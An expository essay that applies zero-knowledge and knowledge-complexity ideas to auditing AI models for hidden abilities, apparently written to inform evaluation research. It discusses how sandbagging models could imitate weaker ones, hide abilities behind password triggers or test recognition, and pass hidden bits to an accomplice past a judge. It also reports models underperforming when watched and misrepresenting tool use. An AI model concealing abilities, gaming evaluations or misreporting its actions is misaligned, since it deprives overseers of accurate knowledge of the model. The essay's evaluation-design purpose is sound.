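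The lemma also requires that the ignorant machine exists. Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* (2025) weakens the corresponding requirement in zero-knowledge, that a simulator exists. His "effectively zero-knowledge" proofs have no simulator, but any proof of that fact within a chosen logical system, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, is too long to write down. To show that a puzzle has a solution, the prover sends a single message proving that either the puzzle or a second formula has one. The second formula has no solution, but there is no short proof of this from the chosen axioms. If it did have one, a simulator could use it to write the same kind of message, because the underlying method hides which solution the prover used (a property called witness indistinguishability). Under three well-studied assumptions, Ilango shows that one-message proofs can have any security property of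 zero-knowledge whose violation a test could detect, such as not helping the reader to solve the puzzle. The cryptographer Amit Sahai told Quanta Magazine, in *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026), that it is "really hard to think of any real-life situation" where this would not be enough. It would not be enough to certify ignorance, however, because no efficient program without the solutions can write such messages for puzzles in general, even though the proof that no simulator exists is too long for the reader to write down. The reader can also forward the message to convince other people, whereas a recording of the graph protocol convinces nobody who wasn't there.

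### An argument without cryptography

The theorem by Mahran described earlier gives a similar asymmetry by comparing which inputs the model and the evaluator can tell apart.

His worked example uses exercise solutions, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten pairs. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot tell apart from that input, which here means any solution with the same final answer.

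Suppose three models take this test. The first reads both the reasoning and the final answer, but always returns a valid solution with the right final answer. The second can read only final answers and returns the same solution. Their replies agree on all 20 inputs, so the judge cannot tell that the first model also reads the reasoning. Mahran calls this emulation from above. The third model misreads 8 as 3, so it must give the same reply to two solutions that are identical except that one ends in 8 and the other in 3. If the judge tries both, the model fails at least one, which is detection from below.

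Mahran proves that no other test this judge can grade would certify more about the distinctions a model draws, so harder questions would not help, but a better judge might. If a second judge checks the reasoning, the two judges together can tell all 20 solutions apart, and a cooperative model can demonstrate that it reads the reasoning. A concealing model can still return valid solutions and fail on every flawed one, just as a model that reads only final answers would.

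A sandbagging detector that treats failure on the first judge's echo test as a sign of concealment would flag the model that honestly misreads 8 as 3 and miss the one that hides its reading of the reasoning. Mahran shows that the same happens in general if the evaluator tries every input and the concealing model presents itself as the evaluator's equal. He recommends also testing detectors on models that are honestly as weak as the concealing models pretend to be.

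Mahran's result on exact imitation holds even against an evaluator with unlimited computing time, because the two models behave identically. In this respect it resembles perfect zero-knowledge. The lemma also covers imitations with flaws that no efficient evaluator could find. Mahran proves that a concealing way of answering exists, but he does not account for the computation it requires. It requires little if the model can run a copy of the weaker model and pass on its replies. A language model usually has no such copy and would have to predict the weaker model's mistakes question by question.

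A bad imitation of a weaker model would not necessarily expose a model that is hiding what it knows. As Mahran notes, any pattern of replies could also come from some honest agent, so an evaluator can recognise a bad imitation only by assuming something about how honest weak models fail. For example, an evaluator who assumes that weak models usually forget to carry digits in long additions would suspect a model that fails at them in some other way.

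His assumption that models carry no memory between questions also matters, because many current evaluations let a model keep notes during a long task. The lemma does not need this assumption, because it concerns the whole transcript. Random replies cause a smaller problem. A model that can't tell two inputs apart but answers at random has at most a 1/4 chance of passing the echo test on both. If the test is repeated five times, the chance of passing all five is at most 1 in 1,024.

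The more hopeful half of the asymmetry has little practical use for language models. A model that can copy its prompt back to the evaluator can distinguish every prompt from every other, in Mahran's sense, even if it understands none of them. It therefore passes every echo test. Its wrong answers show that it is incompetent or uncooperative, but the evaluator cannot determine which through detection from below.

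### When a perfect imitation would matter

Suppose a model that knows something answers every input, forever, exactly as a model that does not know it would. Nobody could use the first model to do anything they could not do with the second, so it is hard to see why its hidden knowledge should worry anyone.

This objection is largely right about people who can only send queries. Under the lemma, an attacker who queries the model counts as another efficient evaluator. If no efficient evaluator can get anything from K that it could not also get from the model I, neither can the attacker. For a model that never changes and stays behind a fixed interface, certifying that the ability never shows would be enough.

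The objection requires the imitation to hold for everyone who reads the output. In Mahran's example, a model can choose between a valid and a flawed solution with the same final answer. A judge who reads only final answers can't tell the two apart, but an accomplice who checks the reasoning receives one bit of hidden information per reply. The model could decide what to send by using an ability that the judge believes it lacks.

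Otherwise, anyone who worries about hidden abilities has to identify a condition missing from the test under which K stops answering like I. For example, K might behave like I unless the prompt contains a trigger, such as a random 128-bit password. An evaluator who doesn't have the password and makes a billion guesses has about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding it. Unless a guess succeeds, the transcripts are the same, so the lemma applies to every efficient evaluator without the password. The person who chose the password can use the ability on the first attempt. Other triggers may be much easier to find, depending on how often they come up in testing.

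A later modification could also make a model that knows stop answering like one that does not. Two models may give the same answers today and different ones after identical further training, much as the circuit-broken and filtered models did. The objection therefore fails if someone steals the weights or a customer can fine-tune the model, and it may fail after the developer's next round of training.

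Finally, the model might detect that it is no longer being tested, so nobody would have to supply a password. Mahran discusses an experiment in which Tice and colleagues told the model Mistral Large to do its best but let it find a developer's note that gave it an incentive to do badly. The model underperformed, then returned to full performance when the researchers deleted a phrase in the system prompt saying that its answers were being monitored. They did not establish why the model behaved this way.

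The evaluator can also use the lemma with the roles reversed. The evaluator now supplies the two sources, test inputs and deployment inputs, and the model has to distinguish them. A model can hold back only in tests that it recognises, because it must treat inputs alike if it can't tell them apart. Suppose the model would show the ability on a fraction *p* of deployment inputs, and no algorithm with a comparable budget can distinguish the two kinds of input with an advantage greater than ε. If an efficient check can recognise a successful answer, the model must show the ability on at least *p* − ε of the test inputs. The proof is the same as before, because running the model and checking its answer is itself a way to distinguish the sources.

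If *p* is 5 percent and ε is 1 percent, the model shows the ability on at least 4 percent of test inputs. The chance that it never shows the ability in 100 independent test inputs is then less than 2 percent. For a model that works over long sessions, each "input" has to be a whole session, including any files, dates and tools that might reveal that the session is a test.

The difficulty is making ε small. Evaluators can record real use and replay it, but they cannot sample future users' requests, and an attacker's password would not appear in their recordings. The bound is also useless when *p* is smaller than ε. With ε at 1 percent, a model that shows its ability on one deployment input in ten thousand could hide it in every test.

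## How much do answers reveal about the knowledge behind them?

A zero-knowledge conversation gives the verifier nothing that it could not have produced alone. Most conversations give away something, and a prover may need to protect only part of what it knows. In *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols* (1990), Feige and Shamir defined two weaker guarantees. A protocol is witness indistinguishable if the verifier cannot tell which of several possible witnesses the prover is using. It is witness hiding if taking part does not help the verifier find a witness. Goldreich and Petrank later measured in bits how much a conversation gives away.

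### Which witness did the prover use?

Many problems have more than one witness. For instance, 9 has four square roots modulo 161: 3, 66, 95 and 158. (The square of 95 is 9,025, which is 56 × 161 + 9.) A prover that claims to know a square root of 9 might be using any of them.

Let T(*w*) be the transcript of a verifier's conversation with a prover that uses the witness *w*. The protocol is witness indistinguishable if, for every efficient verifier and any two witnesses *w*₁ and *w*₂ for the same problem, T(*w*₁) and T(*w*₂) are computationally indistinguishable. This must hold even if the verifier knows both witnesses.

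Every zero-knowledge protocol has this property. Let S be the output of the simulator, the program that writes transcripts without a witness, and let ≈ mean "computationally indistinguishable from".

T(*w*₁) ≈ S and T(*w*₂) ≈ S,

so T(*w*₁) ≈ T(*w*₂).

S is the same in both cases because the simulator never receives a witness.

The reverse does not hold. If a problem has only one witness, there is no other witness to compare it with, so every protocol for the problem is witness indistinguishable, even one in which the prover sends the witness. *Lecture 21* (Katz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with a one-way permutation. The prover claims that the input that produces a string *y* begins with 0, and proves it by sending the input. Only one input produces *y*, so the protocol is witness indistinguishable, but the verifier learns an input that it could not have computed.

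Even when a statement has several witnesses, a protocol can hide which one the prover holds and still reveal a complete witness. *Quantum Statistical Witness Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a prover with unlimited computing time that ignores its own witness, finds the first valid one in alphabetical order, and sends that. The transcript is the same whichever witness the prover started with, so the protocol is witness indistinguishable.

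Witness indistinguishability hides which knowledge the prover used, but not that it has the knowledge. Suppose a language model could have learned some facts about a virus from either a textbook or a restricted report. If its replies have the same distribution in both cases, an evaluator who can only send queries can tell from correct answers that the model knows the facts, but not whether the report was in the training data. A developer that claims to have removed the report would have to show the training record.

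The same problem arises when a model may have either memorised the answer to a well-known question or worked it out, since the reply can be identical. The evaluator can often make progress by asking new questions that the memorised answer does not fit. Two internal methods are indistinguishable only if they produce similar replies to everything an evaluator could feasibly ask.

### Hiding the witness itself

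Witness hiding lets the verifier learn something about the witness, as long as this does not help it produce a complete, valid one. The guarantee depends on how often each problem comes up, so a prover could reveal its witness on problems that almost never occur.

Digital signatures show why this weaker guarantee is useful. A signature cannot be zero-knowledge, because anyone could then forge it without the secret key, but it can still hide the key from everyone who reads it.

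Feige and Shamir proved that a witness-indistinguishable proof of knowledge is also witness hiding if the problem has two independent witnesses, meaning that nobody can feasibly get from one to the other. For example, suppose a verifier could take part in such a protocol and come away with a square root of 9 modulo 161. Someone who wants to factor 161 could then pick 3, square it, act as the prover with 3 as the witness, and see which root the verifier finds. The conversation does not reveal that the prover used 3, so at least half the time the verifier finds a root other than 3 or its negative, 158.

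If it finds 95, then 161 divides 95² − 3², which equals 92 × 98. The highest common factor of 92 and 161 is 23, which gives the factorization 161 = 7 × 23. A verifier that learned square roots in this way could therefore be used to factor numbers. If factoring is infeasible, no efficient verifier can learn them.

Feige and Shamir protect a problem that has only one witness by pairing it with an unrelated problem of the same kind. The prover shows that it can solve at least one of them, without revealing which. Cryptographers have since found other tools for witness hiding, including proofs of ignorance, in which a party shows that it does not know something.

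But some claims cannot be checked without revealing the witness. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a company whose AI system has designed a drug molecule. A possible partner wants evidence that the molecule works, but the company wants to keep its structure secret. Only a laboratory test can show whether the molecule works, and anyone who has a sample to test can work out the structure.

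Their proof uses an idealised version of this problem. It has 2ᵐ possible molecules and *m* tests, and every result is a random pass or fail. A witness is a molecule that passes every test. If *m* is 100, a given molecule has about one chance in 10³⁰ of passing them all, so nobody can find a witness by trial and error.

Now suppose that no molecule passes. A cheating prover can choose one at random, pretend that it passed every test, and otherwise follow the protocol. It then sends the same messages that an honest prover would send if the molecule had passed. The verifier can catch the cheat only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Since an honest prover's messages look the same, the verifier must often learn the structure from an honest prover too.

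Chiesa and colleagues prove that this rules out witness hiding, and therefore zero-knowledge, even if both the prover and the verifier can run much longer than the original computation. The result extends to debate, a method in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. As a remedy, they propose that the laboratory add a digital signature to each result, so that the prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds a full set of signed passes.

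An evaluator trying to verify that a model can design a harmful molecule may face the same difficulty, because a convincing demonstration could reveal the design. A trusted laboratory that signs its results would avoid this. But real test results are not random, and a verifier might be able to use their patterns, so the theorem does not show that every real case needs such a laboratory.

### Many conversations at once

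An evaluator can run many copies of a model at the same time and use one copy's replies to decide what to ask another. Feige and Shamir proved that witness indistinguishability still holds in this setting, for any polynomial number of simultaneous conversations.

The proof for two conversations compares three cases, in which the prover uses the witnesses (*w*₁, *w*₁), (*w*₁, *w*₂) or (*w*₂, *w*₂). If a verifier could tell (*w*₁, *w*₁) from (*w*₂, *w*₂), it could also tell at least one of them from (*w*₁, *w*₂), which differs from each in only one conversation. A verifier that holds both witnesses can play the prover's part in the other conversation. It could therefore tell *w*₁ from *w*₂ in a single conversation, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol is witness indistinguishable.

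With *k* conversations, the verifier's advantage grows at most *k*-fold, as it does for sessions held one after another. Running many copies of the model that learned about a virus therefore helps only a little if even an evaluator who can run both versions of the model can barely distinguish the two possible sources in one session.

This argument does not work for zero-knowledge, because the simulator has no witness, so it cannot play the prover's part in the other conversations. Feige and Shamir constructed a protocol that is zero-knowledge on its own but reveals the whole secret when two copies run at once. The secret is a discrete logarithm, the power to which one must raise a given number to get another, modulo a prime.

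1. The verifier guesses the secret and announces whether it succeeded. An honest verifier almost never does.
2. If the verifier says that it failed, the prover gives an ordinary zero-knowledge proof that it knows the secret.
3. If the verifier says that it succeeded, it must prove this in zero knowledge. If the prover is convinced, it sends the secret.

This is safe in a single conversation, because the prover sends the secret only to a verifier that already has it. But a cheating verifier can talk to two provers, telling one that it failed and the other that it succeeded. It then passes messages between them, so that one prover's proof convinces the other, which then sends the secret.

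Cryptographers devised this protocol to fail, and for decades they did not know whether ordinary protocols fail too. The best-known ordinary protocol is by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. In it, a prover shows that the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover shuffles the colours and encrypts the colour of each point. The verifier picks a line, and the prover reveals the colours at its two ends. If one line in 1,000 breaks the rule, the verifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it, so they must repeat the protocol many times.

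*Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum, 2021) proves that running enough copies of this protocol at once is not zero-knowledge, at least with a natural choice of encryption. A cheating verifier can choose its lines by applying a suitable hash function (a fixed scrambling rule) to the prover's encrypted colours. This gives it a recording that convinces other people and that it could not have made alone. The verifier still cannot tell which colouring the prover used, because the repetition preserves witness indistinguishability.

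Their proof assumes that learning with errors, which means solving linear equations that contain small random mistakes, is hard. This is a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late 2026, Anthropic published theoretical results that "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The theorem uses the general version of learning with errors, which doesn't have the extra structure of those lattices. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, remains confident in its standards, several of which rely on structured lattices.

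Rotem's *Goldreich-Krawczyk Revisited* gives a broader result that does not need this assumption. It covers protocols for hard problems in which the verifier sends only random choices. If many copies of such a protocol run at once, no simulator that treats the verifier as a black box can work. The simulator for the graph-relabelling protocol in the previous section treats the verifier this way.

The relabelling protocol, in which the verifier asks about one of two graphs, shows when such a simulator becomes impractical. If 30 rounds run one after another, the simulator can redo each round separately and needs only about 60 attempts in total. If all 30 run at once, it has to guess all 30 choices together, which takes about a billion attempts on average. The simultaneous version may therefore leak something, but Goldreich and Petrank show that it leaks at most 30 bits.

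### Measuring a leak in bits

The 1985 paper that introduced zero-knowledge also proposed a way to measure how much knowledge a conversation leaks. It rated the leak at *k* bits if a simulator could produce transcripts whose statistical distance from the real ones was at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ plus a negligible amount. (Statistical distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.) The 1989 version dropped this measure as inadequate.

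Goldreich and Petrank explain why this definition failed. A prover could toss a coin and send the full solution to a hard puzzle if it lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. A simulator that always sends nothing has a distance of 1/2, so by this definition the prover leaks only one bit. A prover that reveals only whether the puzzle has a solution gets the same rating.

The definition also caps every protocol's rating at a very low value. Once *k* grows faster than the logarithm of the problem's length, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, so the definition allows a distance of 1 and any output counts as a simulation. A prover that hands over a secret thousands of bits long would get a rating barely above the logarithm of that length.

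Goldreich and Petrank proposed three replacements, all of which give zero for a statistical zero-knowledge protocol.

| Measure | What a leak of at most *k* bits means |
|---|---|
| Oracle | A simulator can ask an all-knowing helper *k* yes-or-no questions. It must produce a transcript at least half the time, and those transcripts must be statistically close to real ones. |
| Fraction | A simulator gets no help, but only a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of its possible coin tosses have to lead to realistic transcripts. |
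| Hint | A simulator receives a *k*-bit hint that depends only on the problem, and not on any coin tosses. |

The oracle and fraction measures never differ by more than a few bits. A simulator that gets *k* answers from the helper in the oracle measure can instead guess them by tossing coins. It guesses all *k* correctly with probability 2⁻ᵏ and then produces a transcript at least half the time, so at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ of its runs are good. The fraction measure is therefore at most one bit higher than the oracle measure.

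In the other direction, the simulator writes down 2ᵏ − 1 random strings of coin tosses, and the helper uses only *k* bits to identify the first good one or report that there is none. With *k* = 3, each of the seven strings has at least a 1 in 8 chance of being good. The chance that none is good is at most (7/8)⁷, or about 39 percent, so the simulator succeeds more than half the time.

For large *k*, the list would be too long to write down. Goldreich and Petrank instead generate it from a short random seed, so the simulator can compute any entry as needed. Their list is about four times as long, which adds two bits to the position. To keep every good string equally likely, the helper sometimes has to refuse, and making up for this adds another two bits. The oracle measure is therefore at most four bits higher than the fraction measure.

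The hint measure can be much higher than the number of questions to the helper. Suppose the verifier sends a random string of *n* bits, and the prover replies with one bit from a table that has an entry for every possible string. A simulator can reproduce the reply by asking the helper one question. A hint must be fixed before the string is chosen, so for some tables it must be at least about a tenth as long as the whole table, which has 2ⁿ entries. Goldreich and Petrank reject the hint measure partly because a conversation should not leak more bits than the prover sends.

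They also consider an average version of the oracle measure, which counts the expected number of questions. Suppose a prover sends a 500-bit secret once in a thousand conversations and otherwise sends nothing. The simulator then asks only half a question on average. By the ordinary oracle measure, the leak is more than 488 bits if the secret is hard enough to compute. The average would be misleading for a dangerous secret, since a single conversation can reveal the whole secret.

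### Square roots, one bit at a time

Under these measures, a random string has a knowledge complexity of zero, however long it is. The factorization of a number *N* has a knowledge complexity of at most the combined length of all the factors but the last, because dividing *N* by the others gives the last one. If *N* has 2,048 bits and is the product of two primes of equal length, the upper limit is 1,024 bits.

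In two further examples, Alice sends much less. Let *N* be the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 23 do. Alice sends Bob a random number that is not a square modulo either prime, such as 5 for the primes 7 and 23. Without the factors, Bob can efficiently narrow the candidates to a group that is half such numbers and half squares, but he has no known efficient way to tell the halves apart. If he picks from the group at random, he is right half the time, so Alice's message gives him at most one bit of knowledge.

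Bob learns nothing from further messages of this kind, because once he has the number 5, he can multiply it by squares to get as many others as he likes, such as 20, 45 and 80.

In the remaining example, Alice agrees to tell Bob whether the square root of any square he chooses is odd or even. Each answer gives Bob at most one bit, but he can factor *N* with about as many answers as *N* has binary digits.

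The attack is easy to follow when 2 is a square modulo both primes, as it is for 7 and 23. Suppose Alice always uses 95, the one of the four roots of 9 modulo 161 that is also a square. Bob knows that 3 is a root of 9 because he started by squaring 3, but he doesn't know Alice's root, *s*.

Bob first sends 36, which is 4 × 9. Alice's root of 36 is 2*s*, minus 161 if 2*s* is larger than 161. Since 2*s* is even and 161 is odd, the result is odd exactly when she had to subtract. So if the root is odd, Bob knows that *s* is at least 81. He keeps multiplying by 4, modulo 161, and each answer roughly halves the range of possible values for *s*.

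| Bob sends | Last digit of Alice's root | What Bob knows about *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 81 to 160 |
| 144 | 0 | 81 to 120 |
| 93 | 0 | 81 to 100 |
| 50 | 1 | 91 to 100 |
| 39 | 0 | 91 to 95 |
| 156 | 1 | 94 or 95 |
| 141 | 1 | 95 |

Bob now has two roots of 9, 3 and 95, and their difference of 92 shares the factor 23 with 161. If he had started from 66 or 95, he would have learned nothing new and would have had to start again, but half of all starting numbers work.

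Anyone can factor 161 without Alice, so the leak matters only for large numbers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit numbers of the kind used in encryption, but that 2,048-bit ones remain secure. For a 2,048-bit number, Bob would need about 2,048 one-digit answers.

### When partial answers betray an ability

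An evaluator who grades Alice's replies one at a time learns only that she can tell whether a number is odd or even, but someone who combines the replies gets the factors. A language model that refuses to give a complete dangerous answer may similarly reveal it through its replies to many small questions. An evaluation that scores each reply separately could miss this, so the certificate should state how many replies the evaluator tried to combine, and how.

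Unreliable answers can also reveal what Alice knows if Bob repeats his questions. Suppose Alice answers each question correctly 75 percent of the time, and her errors are independent. If Bob asks each of his 2,048 questions 100 times and takes the majority answer, he has less than a 1 percent chance of getting any of them wrong. This takes about 200,000 queries, which a computer can send easily. Repetition does not help if Alice always gives the same answer to the same question, as a model does when it samples its replies without randomness.

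Small signs of competence can also reveal that a model has been holding back, even if the evaluator learns no new facts. A model might try to look as though it is guessing on yes-or-no questions but get 55 percent right. This would look like luck after 20 questions, but after 1,000 the model would have about 550 correct answers, and a guesser would get at least that many right less than one time in a thousand. The evaluator could conclude that the model knows something about the subject, but not whether it would score 60 or 100 percent if it did its best.

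The number of replies is a poor guide to how much they reveal together. A thousand last digits of square roots may reveal nearly a thousand bits, while a thousand of Alice's non-squares reveal one bit in total. Goldreich and Petrank prove that, by the fraction measure, *t* consecutive conversations leak at most *t* times as much as one. The simulator must work for verifiers with any prior information, because someone who already has most of a secret may need only a small reply to learn the rest.

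This makes it possible to limit what a user could gain. Take a problem whose solutions are easy to check, and suppose that a conversation worth *k* bits lets a user solve it with probability *p*. The user could instead have run the simulator and solved the problem alone with probability about *p*/2ᵏ. Ten bits therefore reduce the user's effort by a factor of at most about 1,000. A system that answered only yes or no, and allowed only ten questions, would stay within this limit whatever it knew.

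A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry more than 16 bits, so a language model's reply of 1,000 tokens could carry over 16,000. To show that the reply reveals less, someone would need a simulator for that model, which nobody has. Each simulator also establishes only an upper limit on what the reply reveals, and Goldreich and Petrank note that a lowest such limit may not exist.

Even an exact figure for the leak would measure what the evaluator gained, not what the model holds. Knowledge complexity is zero both for a model that stores the factors of *N* but never reveals them and for one that has never seen them. The figure also depends on the evaluator, because someone who can already factor *N* gains nothing from being told the factors.

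When a model gets every question right on an exam, an evaluator with the answer key could have written the same answers by copying it, so they add nothing to what the evaluator can compute. They are still strong evidence that the model knows the subject, because a model without that knowledge would almost certainly have answered differently.

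## How many queries would it take to find a rarely triggered ability?

A behavioral evaluation can detect an ability only if at least one query elicits it. If a model shows the ability only when its input contains a trigger, the number of queries needed to find it depends on how often the evaluator's queries contain that trigger.

Let ε now stand for that frequency, and suppose the inputs are independent. One query misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, and *m* queries all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Let η be the chance of a miss that the evaluator will accept, and so the error rate on the certificate. To get e^(−εm) down to η, the evaluator needs about

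m = ln(1/η) / ε

queries. At 95 percent confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so a trigger that appears in one input per million takes about 3 million queries. The first hit comes after a million queries on average, but an evaluator who stops there will miss the trigger 37 percent of the time. Raising the confidence to 99 percent takes 4.6 million queries, whereas a trigger ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

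A random 128-bit password has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An evaluator who never repeats a guess must try 95 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding the right one. At a billion guesses a second, that takes about 10²² years.

The formula also gives the trigger rates an evaluator can rule out when *n* queries produce no hit: at 95 percent confidence, any rate above about 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this "rule of three" to eight published test suites. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so even if none produces a hit, the rate could still be as high as one in 701. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 would show no misbehavior 59 percent of the time.

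These figures are too optimistic for most real tests, because test writers often produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur calculates that the effective sample size is only about 29 percent of the number of prompts. Three million such prompts would provide about as much information as 880,000 independent ones.

Models also usually sample their replies at random, so a prompt with the right trigger may not reveal the ability on the first attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of the questions. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them. In the formula,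 ε must therefore be the chance that a single query both contains the trigger and gets a revealing reply.

### When test inputs differ from real use

A trigger that is rare in testing may be common in deployment. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain few snowy roads, though a customer in a snowy region encounters them on nearly every trip. Srivastava models this with two input distributions, one for evaluation, where the trigger appears with probability at most ε, and one for deployment, where it appears with probability at least *d*.

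The evaluator wants to estimate the deployment risk, the average loss per input in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let L be the gap between a model's average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. If a safe model and an unsafe one differ only on trigger inputs, their deployment risks differ by at least *d*L.

With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the evaluator's *m* random inputs contains the trigger. Both models then produce the same transcript, and the evaluator has to give both the same estimate. Whatever the estimate is, its errors for the two models add up to at least *d*L, so they average at least *d*L/2. Srivastava's proof gives away a factor of two and concludes that, for at least one of the models, the expected error is at least

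(dL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If a trigger appears in one test input per million but in half of all deployment inputs, and L is 1, the bound on the error after 100,000 queries is 0.11. An error of that size matters because the two models' true risks might be 0 and 0.5.

### Why clever questions may not help

This bound covers only passive evaluators, who draw their inputs at random. Human testers read each reply before choosing what to ask next. To cover them, Srivastava considers a trigger with no pattern. A hash function assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε are the triggers. He picks the function at random from a family in which the numbers for any *m* different inputs are independent.

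The replies so far depend only on the numbers of the inputs already tried, so they give no information about the number of any other input. Whichever new input the evaluator tries next, it has probability ε of being a trigger. Over *m* queries, the chance of at least one hit is at most *m*ε. In Battleship, a player can follow up a hit because ships cover neighbouring squares. If each ship covered only one square and was placed at random, no strategy would beat trying the squares in an arbitrary order.

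From this, Srivastava derives a lower bound on the adaptive evaluator's expected error:

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

The table uses the same values as before: ε is one in a million, *d* is one half and L is 1.

| Queries | Chance that random sampling misses the trigger | Passive bound on the error | Adaptive bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.125 | 0.00000025 |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 0.113 | 0.00000023 |
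| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 0.046 | 0 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% | 0.006 | 0 |

The adaptive bound is tiny because Srivastava fixes the deployment distribution before he places the trigger. Real users then hit the trigger no more often than the evaluator does, about once in a million inputs. The bound means only that the evaluator cannot reliably tell a risk of zero from a risk of one in a million, which would worry few people.

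The intermediate result, that no strategy finds the trigger with probability above *m*ε, is more useful. It applies when the trigger is a random password, and someone who knows the password can put it in every input, which makes *d* equal to 1. The argument for the passive bound then gives an expected error of at least L/4 after any feasible number of adaptive queries. Srivastava attributes such a large gap between *d* and ε to cryptography. But a stored password is enough to create the gap if the evaluator can only send queries, and cryptography is needed only if the evaluator can read the weights.

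Both bounds assume that the unsafe model's outputs reveal nothing about the ability unless the input contains the trigger. The passive bound also assumes independent test inputs and an evaluator who never sees deployment inputs. The adaptive bound also assumes that the trigger has no pattern. Srivastava constructed these models as worst cases, and he acknowledges that typical trained models may not behave this way.

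### A probe that already works

Srivastava also gives a more encouraging result for evaluators with white-box access. Suppose they have a probe that reads the model's internal state and reports whether the trigger is active. Let γ be the probe's rate of correct positives plus its rate of correct negatives, minus 1. To estimate the deployment risk to within *r*, with failure probability η, his formula requires

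18 ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

samples from deployment and as many from evaluation. If the probe is right 90 percent of the time in both cases, γ is 0.8. With *r* and η both at 0.05, the formula gives about 62,000 samples of each kind. The trigger's rarity in testing does not appear in it.

But the result assumes that the probe works, and the dispute is over whether anyone can build such a probe. To measure how often the probe detects an active trigger, evaluators need inputs that activate the trigger, which means they must have already found it. They could test the probe on other models with known triggers, but then they would have to assume that it works equally well on this one.

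The assumption that evaluators have deployment samples is also strong. If they can run the model on 740 random deployment inputs and grade the replies, they can use the average loss to estimate the risk to the same accuracy without any probe.

### Triggers that an evaluator can guess

Many triggers are likely to be guessable, because people who plant triggers need to remember them, and a model that learns by itself to hold back has to use some feature that its inputs contain. A trigger that is a date in a given decade has about 3,650 candidates, and trying each in five formats takes about 18,000 queries. If the trigger is a single word from a list of 50,000, trying them all takes 50,000 queries. Randomly drawn test prompts might almost never include either trigger.

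This is consistent with Srivastava's theorem because a date is not a randomly placed trigger. Instead of assuming that test inputs resemble real ones, the evaluator assumes that the trigger is on a list. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model hides an ability, and a 90 percent chance that any trigger it has is on the list. If testing the whole list reveals no hidden ability, the chance that the model has one falls to about 1.1 percent. Repeating the list would not lower it further.

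Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about skilled testers. Suppose a testing campaign would find a problem in 90 percent of unsafe models and report a problem in 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single clean campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable model has a rate of 1 in 2,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the tester sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies before it. To estimate the 90 percent figure, evaluators must run the campaign on a model known to have the problem. A model that behaves differently when tested may be harder to catch than the known model.

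If the ability appears whenever the model sees no signs of a test, evaluators need realistic inputs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to produce them. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled almost all of the traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations and 5.4 percent of real traffic. For a model that hides the ability whenever it recognises a test, replaying conversations could raise ε from nearly zero to nearly the deployment rate.

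The sampling limit still applies to anything that is also rare in deployment. OpenAI says the method works down to rates of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a million replayed ones.

Replays can also be inaccurate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted rate. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replayed environment and the real one. The median error across all behaviors and models was a factor of 1.5.

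### Forecasting rare behavior from smaller samples

An evaluator can sometimes forecast a rare behavior without having seen it. A query that fails to produce a harmful reply may still have a small chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they use the way the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries to make their forecasts.

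Suppose the best of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the best of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the best of 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of trend to the ten highest values in their sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a trend for many distributions, though not all.

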